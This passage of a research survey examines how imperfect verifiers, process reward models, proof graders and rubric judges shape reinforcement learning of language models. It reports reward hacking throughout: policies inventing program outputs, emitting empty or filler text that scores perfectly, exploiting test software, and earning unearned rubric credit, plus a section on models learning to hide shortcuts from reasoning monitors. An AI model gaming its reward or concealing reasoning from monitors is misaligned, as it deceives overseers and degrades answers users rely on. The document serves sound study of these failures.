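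| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers call the outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors mostly caused delay, in which the policy learns more slowly but ends near the accuracy it would have reached with an accurate verifier. OLMo's 80.0% falls fairly far short for a delay, though the gap might have shrunk with more training. In the two rows with random errors, false positives were worse for Qwen at J = 0.5, while false negatives were worse for OLMo.

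Systematic false negatives also delayed learning rather than preventing it, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that made the language detector misclassify its output. Both then learned the arithmetic. Avoidance isn't always possible, since a verifier that rejects every answer in some subject leaves the policy nothing to learn from in that subject.

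Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every output then earned the full reward, so rewards within each group barely differed, and accuracy stopped improving. The gain from training is smaller than it appears in the table, because Qwen already solved 53.3% of the sums before training when the researchers sampled its outputs less randomly.

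Guaranteeing a reward for the word "Certainly" caused a plateau, while doing the same for "python" caused a collapse. The policies rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and usually worked out the sum as before. Those rewarded for "python" wrote a short program, which they could not run, and made up its output. Training reinforced this whole habit along with the word. In one example, the policy gave −33.054 as the answer to the sum above, which is 79.637.

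The plateaued Qwen policy could still do the sums. Given 16 attempts at each, it solved 90.0%, almost the same as the policy trained with an accurate verifier (91.0%). The "python" policy solved 4.0% in 16 attempts, compared with 86.2% before training.

### What decides between plateau and collapse

To predict the outcome for a given trigger t, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage. They take the set S of outputs that contain t, compute the advantage A* that each would get from an accurate verifier, and average:

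$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} A^*_i$$

C(t) is positive if outputs containing the trigger are right more often than the policy's other outputs, and negative if they are right less often. The researchers chose about 60 three-word phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs, and trained a separate policy with each one as the trigger. Four examples show the pattern.

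| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of outputs at the start | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage spreads whether it is common or rare, because it is reinforced along with correct outputs, and the result is a plateau. A phrase with a negative conditional advantage spreads only if it is common enough at the start for the false reward to outweigh the true one. "Let me verify" was too rare and faded away. "Reason step by" was common enough to spread, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions over and over without giving an answer.

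Two phrases with almost the same conditional advantage therefore led to very different policies, one almost perfect and the other useless. Both phrases appeared in a small minority of outputs before training, so a developer who measured α then would probably have found both verifiers tolerable.

A verifier with a lower error rate can even train a worse policy. The researchers took the verifier that accepted approximate answers and removed half of its accepted range, so that it accepted approximate answers only above the correct one, or only below it. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers, but the policies it trained did worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because errors in both directions roughly cancel, while a one-sided range keeps pushing the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

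The effect also depends on the starting policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger did it no harm. But the model was already good at producing nearly correct answers, and training it with a verifier that accepted them made it collapse at every tolerance the researchers tried except the smallest, 0.0001, where it plateaued. The answer checker in which Xin found false positives on large whole numbers uses the same 0.0001 tolerance.

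Triggers also became much less harmful when they worked only some of the time. When the verifier accepted "python" in 80% of cases, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, neither policy exploited the trigger. A likely explanation, based on the formula for the average advantage, is that once the verifier accepts more than half of a group, an output accepted only half the time earns less than the average, so training discourages it. A verifier that errs unpredictably can therefore be safer than one that errs less often but always on the same kind of output.

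Using an accurate verifier at some steps also helped. Every tenth step was enough to make the plateaus temporary, but preventing the "python" collapse required every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work.

The experiment was limited to planted errors in one arithmetic task so that the true reward would be known at every step, but the pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. Conditional advantage is harder to measure in practice, because the developer must already know the trigger.

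### "Good enough" and "destructive"

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports small losses from noisy rewards, while *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports large ones.

Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MBPP's programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they reversed every test result for the whole group of programs with a fixed probability. The average reward late in training stayed within one point of the noise-free result at the rates they tested up to 20%, fell by about two points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the small differences, with a 95% interval at 20% noise that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

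Such noise does little harm because reversing a whole group simply changes the sign of every advantage in it. The policy gets the right advantages with probability 1 − f and their exact opposites with probability f, which average to

$$(1-f)A - fA = (1-2f)A$$

Since α and β both equal f, the factor 1 − 2f is again J. As long as f is below one half, the correct signal outweighs the incorrect one over many visits to the same problem.

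Reversing the results of individual programs did more damage than reversing those of whole groups at the same rate. With 10% noise, the best reward was 0.864 for individual programs and 0.891 for whole groups, compared with 0.900 without noise, though the 0.864 figure is based on only two runs. Part of the reason may be that errors within a group also increase σ. For a simple accept-or-reject reward on a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, the average gap is 0.8/0.30 = 2.7 when whole groups are flipped and 0.8/0.38 = 2.1 when individual verdicts are flipped.

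Zhu and Kang studied wrong reference answers instead. Other researchers had built a dataset from a model's own mistakes and reported that training on it worked nearly as well as training on correct answers. But many of the "mistakes" were right, because a problem had several valid answers or an answer checker had missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang removed the 16.4% of the data that they identified as correct and trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the rest. On three groups of mathematics tests, it scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than when it was trained with correct references, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

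In these experiments, the same wrong answer was rewarded every time the problem came up. Suppose a policy gives the correct answer to a problem 50% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time and other wrong answers 20% of the time. If the reference is that particular wrong answer, the verifier rejects every correct output and accepts 60% of the wrong ones, so J for this problem is 1 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.6. Further training on the problem reinforces the wrong answer instead of averaging the error out. The model in the experiments received much more reward on the wrong references than on the correct ones, presumably because the wrong references matched what it already tended to write.

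When the references were random whole numbers, accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below the untrained model's. An output that matches a random number is almost certainly wrong, so J is slightly negative in this case as well, which may partly explain the drop.

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Gupta and Joshi reconcile them by noting that one concerns random flips and the other concerns wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. At 10% noise, Plesner's policy lost 0.6 points and Zhu and Kang's lost 1.5, a gap of less than a point, although the tasks were different.

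At a 50% noise rate, wrong references seem to do less harm than flipped verdicts. Zhu and Kang's policies lost only a little over three points on MATH, because half of the problems still had correct references. Flipping half of all verdicts makes J zero on every problem. A noise rate is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also say whether the noise affects references or verdicts.

Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and found errors in 62%. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones. In their mathematics experiments, methods that adjust the training algorithm for noise didn't recover the accuracy lost to noisy data.

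Plesner and colleagues also tried verifiers with natural errors, by having language models predict whether each program would pass its tests. The results fit Zhu and Kang's title better than their own. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best reward was 0.871, close to the 0.900 from actually running the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best reward was 0.704, and it ended at 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. They did only one training run with each judge, and they explicitly do not claim robustness to persistent biases.

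One result doesn't fit the J analysis, which predicts that a model should learn nothing from random rewards because J is zero. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, which was released after the model. One explanation is that Qwen had memorised much of MATH, since it could complete more than half of the problems from the first 60% of their text. Researchers still dispute the cause, but a rise in this model's score on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a verifier works.

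### What happens with real verifiers

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of error a verifier makes matters more than how often it makes one. Random errors usually just delay learning. False positives that the policy can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger either gradually reduce accuracy or have little effect.

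In the reported cases of collapse, researchers had not deliberately broken the verifier. One judge model tended to accept answers that contained only the opening words of an argument, and a policy trained against it wrote only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. Training against another judge led to collapse in five of ten runs on MATH, and most of the outputs it accepted were empty. Judges that apply rubrics have similar weaknesses.

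By contrast, weak tests for MBPP raised the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out problems, and the share of wrong programs the tests accepted didn't grow over 800 steps. A wrong program that passes weak tests usually misses some special case, and these cases differ from problem to problem. There may therefore have been no single habit for the policy to learn that works on every problem, as "Thought Process:" does.

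Policies can also learn to exploit a verifier from examples they see before reinforcement learning. In one study, researchers first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which exploited the test software. Two models, both from the Qwen family, began exploiting it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. A Llama model of similar size did not exploit it, so whether a false positive is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the verifier.

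The survey's conclusion is well supported for the models researchers have studied, but those models are a narrow group. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and several central results rest on a single run.

### Process reward models as the reward

A PRM gives a policy many more chances to earn a false reward than an answer check does, because it scores every step and has no reference answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested what two kinds of PRM respond to, then trained policies against them. One was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM that accepted most of the wrong steps in Agrawal's tests. The other, Skywork, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed.

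They began by editing existing solutions. Rewording, lengthening or shortening a solution rarely changed either PRM's score by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, as expected of a good verifier. Edits that broke the logic should have lowered the scores sharply, but often didn't.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen PRM | Average change, Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
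| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

A correct solution to one problem does not solve another, yet swapping the question lowered the solution's score by an average of only 0.32 with one PRM and 0.20 with the other. The paper is inconsistent about which PRM handles this edit better. It favours Skywork in its discussion, but Qwen does better on the averages it reports. Both PRMs gave many mismatched solutions a high score.

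The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, using only a PRM's score as the reward. Their main result is that the policy earned PRM rewards above 0.9 while its accuracy was below 4%. This happened with both PRMs, but in different ways.

With the smallest Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 3% to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, and rewording brought it down to 0.472. The part that disappeared is

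$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

The other 57% of the gain didn't depend on the wording, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy hardly changed. The same kind of edit had barely affected the larger Skywork model's scores for ordinary solutions, so a test on ordinary solutions would have given little warning that a policy could raise its scores through style.

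With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no error. The researchers scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, so adding a step could never raise the score and might lower it, which made it safest to claim nothing. The PRM arguably worked as intended by checking for wrong steps, and the fault lay in using the absence of wrong steps as the whole reward.

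AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size, so the policy had few correct solutions to learn from, and cheating may have been the only way to raise its reward. But Gupta and Joshi cite a similar failure on the much easier GSM8K problems, where a policy's accuracy fell from 71% to 31% after training with a PRM as the reward. Collapse is not inevitable, since *Math-Shepherd* trained a useful policy with its PRM's rewards. Keeping an answer check in the reward should at least prevent the empty solutions. One way to combine the two is to use the PRM only when every solution in a group fails the answer check.

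### Penalising what the model writes

Even an accurate judge of written reasoning can train a model to change what it writes instead of what it does. For example, if developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it may learn to take them without mentioning them.

Either way, fewer shortcuts would appear in the written reasoning, so anyone who looked only there would see an improvement. In the second case, the penalty would have made the reasoning unreliable for developers trying to find the shortcuts.

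Google says in its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, so that its models' reasoning stays useful for monitoring. The commentator thezvi, who quotes this precaution in *Gemini 4 Argon*, adds that practices like Google's don't seem to have put enough pressure on models to damage this kind of monitoring much, though monitoring is getting harder for other reasons.

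Process supervision also rewards or penalises what the policy writes, so it can carry the same risk. How serious the risk is depends on what the written steps are for. In a mathematical proof, the written argument is the product, so a policy gains little by concealing a doubtful step, because a strict verifier can penalise the gap. A model's private working before it answers doesn't have to be complete, so a missing thought doesn't look like an error. Yu's experiments also suggest that on some tasks the model hardly needs the text to reach its answer.

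Developers can reduce the risk by scoring only the explanation that the user receives, not the private reasoning. But they then lose step-by-step feedback on the text where a reasoning model does most of its reasoning. If they do score the private reasoning, fewer written errors are weak evidence of better reasoning unless they also check something the model can't change by rewording, such as which actions it took or whether its method works on a new problem.

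## Can reasoning be verified where there is no answer key?

Good and bad proofs of a statement both end with that statement, so comparing final answers can't tell them apart. Medical advice and essays have no single right answer to compare against. The proof checker Lean can check a proof, but only after someone has written it in a formal language. For everything else, developers have a language model grade the work, and how reliable the grades are depends on that model's judgement.

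### A model that grades its own proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model both to write proofs in ordinary language and to grade them.

They trained the verifier first. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write candidate proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or missing details got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof without any reference solution, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.

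Under that reward, a verifier that correctly scores a flawed proof 0 gets full reward even if the faults it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the first one's reports. The meta-verifier rates whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. Its rating multiplies the first verifier's reward, so a right score with invented faults gets little reward. The average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the rating and part of the reward, so some of the rise could come from the first verifier learning to write reports that get higher ratings without being more accurate.

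The generator, which writes the proofs, then trained with the verifier's score as its reward. When asked to grade its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. So the researchers made it write a self-assessment after every proof and, for responses in the right format, set the reward to

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,m\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)$$

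Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives its own proof, and m is the rating of the generator's self-assessment. Suppose an honest self-assessment gets m = 1. A worthless proof then gets a reward of 0.24 if the generator grades it honestly and 0 if the generator gives it a perfect score. A half-right proof gets 0.62 with an honest grade and at most 0.50 with an inflated one. A complete proof that the generator grades as complete gets 1. The generator therefore gets a small reward for grading a failed proof honestly and a much larger one for correcting it.

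As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new labelled proofs to keep up. Shao and colleagues used extra computation to produce the labels. The verifier writes many independent reports on a new proof, and the meta-verifier checks each report of a fault several times. A report counts if most of those checks confirm it. If enough confirmed reports give the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If the checks confirm no faults, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to human experts or is discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. However, if every report misses a flaw, the flawed proof enters the training data labelled as correct.

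In November 2025, the finished model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved four and part of a fifth from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. Finding them took a lot of computation. For each problem, the search started with 64 proofs and 64 reports on each proof, or 4,096 reports before the first revision. It stopped when one proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

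The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed every check, and for the unsolved problems the generator could usually identify the errors in its attempt. This is good evidence that the verifier works on competition problems, although only 24 were tested. Some of the paper's other comparisons are weaker evidence because the researchers' own verifier did the grading.

### How often proof graders are wrong

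In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more advanced mathematics. Experts with doctoral-level training marked 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral exam problems. They read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. The table converts the results to the usual error rates.

| Verifier | Flawed proofs accepted (α) | Valid proofs rejected (β) | J |
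|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 26.7% | 21.1% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.3% | 4.8% | 0.34 |

These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary proofs because the researchers kept proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed. Still, the verifiers differed widely. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote proofs at least as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro but accepted twice as many flawed ones. On 31 problems that the researchers used to test both writing and checking proofs, the better provers rejected more of the flawed proofs but also tended to reject more of the valid ones.

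In 94 of 95 cases where GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof, it had penalised something the experts let pass, such as a conventional omission or an unusual choice of notation. Its 112 false positives, where it accepted a flawed proof, are more worrying, since two thirds involved errors of reasoning, including unjustified leaps, circular arguments and false claims.

GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of flawed proofs, but that share falls to 55% when only objections that match the experts' analysis count. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on a wrong or incomplete objection, which is the problem the meta-verifier was meant to prevent.

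Kong and colleagues tried the same remedy on a 35-billion-parameter model. The table shows how the model did on 94 proofs outside the training data as they added each component.

| Training, cumulative | α | β | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 23.9% | 0.28 |
| Reward for the right verdict | 32.7% | 34.5% | 0.33 |
| Reward for the right reasons as well | 27.9% | 33.9% | 0.38 |
| More proofs labelled by experts | 20.2% | 43.2% | 0.37 |
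| Repaired proofs added as valid examples | 23.0% | 18.6% | 0.58 |
| Eight reviews, all of which must accept | 15.0% | 20.6% | 0.64 |

Rewarding the reasons helped, but the gain was only a few proofs on this small test. The repaired proofs made the largest difference, because most of the expert-labelled proofs were flawed and the verifier had learned to reject too readily. Step verifiers trained on PRM800K accept steps too readily, because most of the steps in that dataset are correct. The finished verifier did better than GPT-5.5 on the same 94 proofs (J = 0.43), but it had trained on other proofs of the same kind.

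### Do smaller models suffice?

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifiers with four open models of 20 billion to 122 billion parameters. All six judged model-written proofs of olympiad problems from three datasets. Human graders had marked the proofs, and where they used a seven-point scale, only full marks counted as correct.

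Mean balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models accepted more flawed proofs, with an average α about 13 points higher, while β differed by only about one point. (The paper calls a detected error a positive, so its false negatives are false positives here.)

The verifiers differed more in consistency, which the researchers measured by asking each one for a verdict on the same proof three times and counting how often all three verdicts agreed. Smaller models were up to 25% less consistent. A consistent verifier isn't necessarily accurate, since one that accepts every proof gives the same verdict every time. But when a verifier is inconsistent, the verdict a user gets can depend on the run.

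The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. One prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading made models reject many valid proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27%. Naik and colleagues suspect that a verifier checking a proof line by line misses the overall structure that resolves an apparent gap.

They also looked at why GPT-OSS-120B accepted flawed proofs. In one case, it repeated an invalid step involving inequalities and approved it. In another, it supplied a missing argument itself, then approved the proof as though the argument had been there. One prompt makes use of this second behavior by telling the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repairs are not trivial.

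No single prompt caught every error, but with a set of 12, GPT-OSS-120B caught all but a few of the errors in 140 flawed proofs. Those prompts were too strict to use alone, with β as high as 37%. The researchers therefore checked each proof with 12 calls instead of one, using eight different prompts, and accepted it if at least eight calls did. On one dataset, this raised the smaller Qwen model's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%, roughly level with the much larger models.

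### When one objection is enough

The last row of Kong's second table uses a stricter rule, which Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examine in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Several reviewers read the proof, and a single objection from any of them is enough to reject it. If each reviewer has error rates α and β and their errors are independent, then n reviewers together have

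$$\alpha_n = \alpha^n, \qquad \beta_n = 1-(1-\beta)^n$$

A proof is accepted only if no reviewer objects, so a flawed proof passes only if every reviewer misses the flaw. The table starts from a lenient reviewer with α = 0.4 and β = 0.05.

| Reviews | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 14% | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.07% | 34% | 0.66 |
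| 64 | almost none | 96% | 0.04 |

Three reviews are much better than one, but 64 would reject nearly everything. For two reviews, the formulas give

$$J_2 = (1-\beta)^2-\alpha^2 = J\,(1+\alpha-\beta)$$

so, as long as J is positive, a second review raises J only if α is larger than β. Pessimism therefore suits lenient verifiers such as Claude Opus 4.8 in Kong's test and would do little for GPT-5.5, whose two error rates were close.

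In best-of-N sampling, though, the ratio (1 − β)/α matters more than J, and requiring a proof to pass n independent reviews raises that ratio to the power n. In the example, it grows from 2.4 with one review to about 13 with three and 1,000 with eight. A search that can keep generating proofs can discard some valid ones, which may be why DeepSeek's search could require 64 clean reviews.

In practice, reviews by the same model are far from independent. Before the eight-review rule, Kong's verifier had α = 0.23 and β = 0.19. If errors were independent, the rule would have reduced α almost to zero and raised β to about 0.81. The actual rates were 0.15 and 0.21. The reviewers mostly missed the same flaws and objected to the same valid proofs, so the rule reduced α and raised β far less than the formula predicts. This also limits what extra computation can achieve, because more reviews won't catch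 a flaw that no reviewer is able to see.

Huang and colleagues tested three ways to assign reviewers to a proof. In the first, every reviewer reads the whole proof. In the second, each reviewer examines a different short passage. In the third, the progressive version, one reviewer reads the whole proof, then others check its halves and then its quarters, stopping when anyone finds an error. On 1,000 olympiad proofs, the progressive version cut GPT-5-mini's α from about 0.34 to 0.18 but raised β from 0.08 to 0.15.

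Majority voting made almost no difference in their experiments. If each review has only a 20% chance of catching a subtle flaw, most reviews will miss it however many there are, so the majority will accept the proof. With eight independent reviews, the chance that at least one catches the flaw is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%.

The researchers then read some of the rejected proofs that the datasets labelled correct.

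| Verifier | Cases read | Real, critical error | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

They judged that in about half or more of the stronger models' "false negatives", the model had found a serious error that the human graders had missed. The samples are small, and they had an interest in the result. Still, a strong verifier's measured β partly reflects mistakes in the human grades, so these datasets may no longer be accurate enough to rank the best verifiers.

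### Rubrics as rewards

Nobody can prove that a piece of medical advice is good, but a doctor can list what it ought to contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into rewards. Each question has its own rubric of k criteria. A judge model decides whether the response meets each criterion (cⱼ is 1 if it does and 0 if not), and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

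$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

With one criterion, "the final answer matches the reference", this reduces to an ordinary answer check.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. A shortened version of the rubric is below, with the weight the researchers gave each category.

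| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower, safer dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
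| Avoids giving the full dose without mentioning the risks | Pitfall | 0.9 |

Adding up the weights of the criteria can give a response with the wrong dose a higher score than one with the right dose. Suppose a response works through the formula, discusses the patient's values, mentions the risk of overcorrection and then recommends all 780 mEq. It meets criteria worth 2.9 out of 5.3 and scores 0.55. A second response gives the right dose, saying only to give about 150 mEq because a faster correction would be risky. It scores 2.6 out of 5.3, or 0.49.

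Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, so it could treat a wrong dose as decisive. This version worked best overall. They used GRPO to train one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The medical model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, than a model trained on ratings the judge gave without a rubric.

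In a smaller experiment, training with the unaided ratings led to a HealthBench score of 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer but no rubric raised the score to 31.7%. Rubrics that a model wrote without seeing reference answers gave 32.0%, and rubrics it wrote from reference answers gave 35.9%, about the same as rubrics written by people (34.8%). So a rubric can replace a reference answer, but the best model-written rubrics were themselves based on reference answers. GPT-4o-mini also graded the main results, so it is unclear whether the policies improved or learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly.

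### Two ways to exploit a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies against one judge and had a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the same responses with the same rubrics. Before training, they measured how often various judges disagreed with the panel's majority.

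| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly denied | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The paper calls these false-positive and false-negative rates, but they and the share of agreements add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all verdicts. The α used elsewhere is the share of unmet criteria that a judge credits, so it is higher than the false-positive figures in the table.

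In each field, the researchers trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share of the training judge's newly credited criteria, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, those policies appeared to be learning mostly how to get credit they hadn't earned. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

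HealthBench scores fit this account. Under the weaker judge, the medical policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. Under the stronger judge, the score was still improving when training ended.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, the judge credited a response that met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something that the response implied but never stated. In the other 29%, the response was only on the right topic. The bicarbonate rubric has a criterion with several parts. If a judge credits the response recommending 780 mEq for showing its steps and overlooks the missing safer dose, the response's score rises from 0.55 to 0.68.

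Running the panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were without it. A shrinking difference means that the policy has absorbed the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, this measure of absorption tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. The training judge's reward kept rising until about the end of every run, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

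A stronger judge solves only part of the problem. In medicine, the panel of three models preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

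The cause is probably how the rubrics assign credit. In the rubrics the researchers examined, 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, and only 9% required the judge to verify a claim or check that something was absent. Adding a sentence can therefore earn credit and rarely loses any. Even a perfect judge would reward a long response with a few false statements, because no criterion covers them. In the terms used for other verifiers, this judge's α would be zero if the target is meeting the criteria, but could be high if the target is a good answer.

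Better negative criteria are difficult to write because the ways an answer can go wrong are harder to list than the facts it should include. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria from their machine-written rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%.

The panel is made up of language models, and each configuration had only one training run. But the best-known bias of model judges, favoring long answers, is unlikely to explain the verdicts without rubrics, because the judges preferred the shorter answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar result in clinical consultation. One judge scored the same responses on two sets of criteria, and training raised the score for coverage but lowered it on physicians' criteria that the reward had left out. Without a rubric, judges from two model families also preferred the untrained model there.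 In writing and dialogue, however, both preferred the trained model, and in science they disagreed. Rubric training may therefore do less harm where factual errors matter less, though a model judge's preference in prose is weaker evidence than physicians' criteria.

Other work puts the blame more on the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as

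$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

and defines reward hacking as optimisation that accumulates on the bias, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that vouch for themselves. Mahmoud's results suggest a further term for whatever the rubric leaves out. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking by the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's on unfamiliar tasks. The paper points out that a fixed bias in either judge can't make the gap grow. However, this test can't detect a missing criterion, because both judges apply the same rubric.

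Rubrics can also list errors instead of desired qualities. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, gave a model wrong solutions along with the correct answers and had it describe what had gone wrong. This produced about 250 error patterns each for coding, mathematics and chemical engineering. A judge then rejects any new solution that matches a pattern. The lists improved the detection of wrong solutions by up to 11.6%. When used as a training reward, they approached the results of answer checking with less than 20% as many reference answers. The method needs an answer key at the start, and the lists will miss errors that the policy learns to make later.

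### Using a reasoning model as the reward

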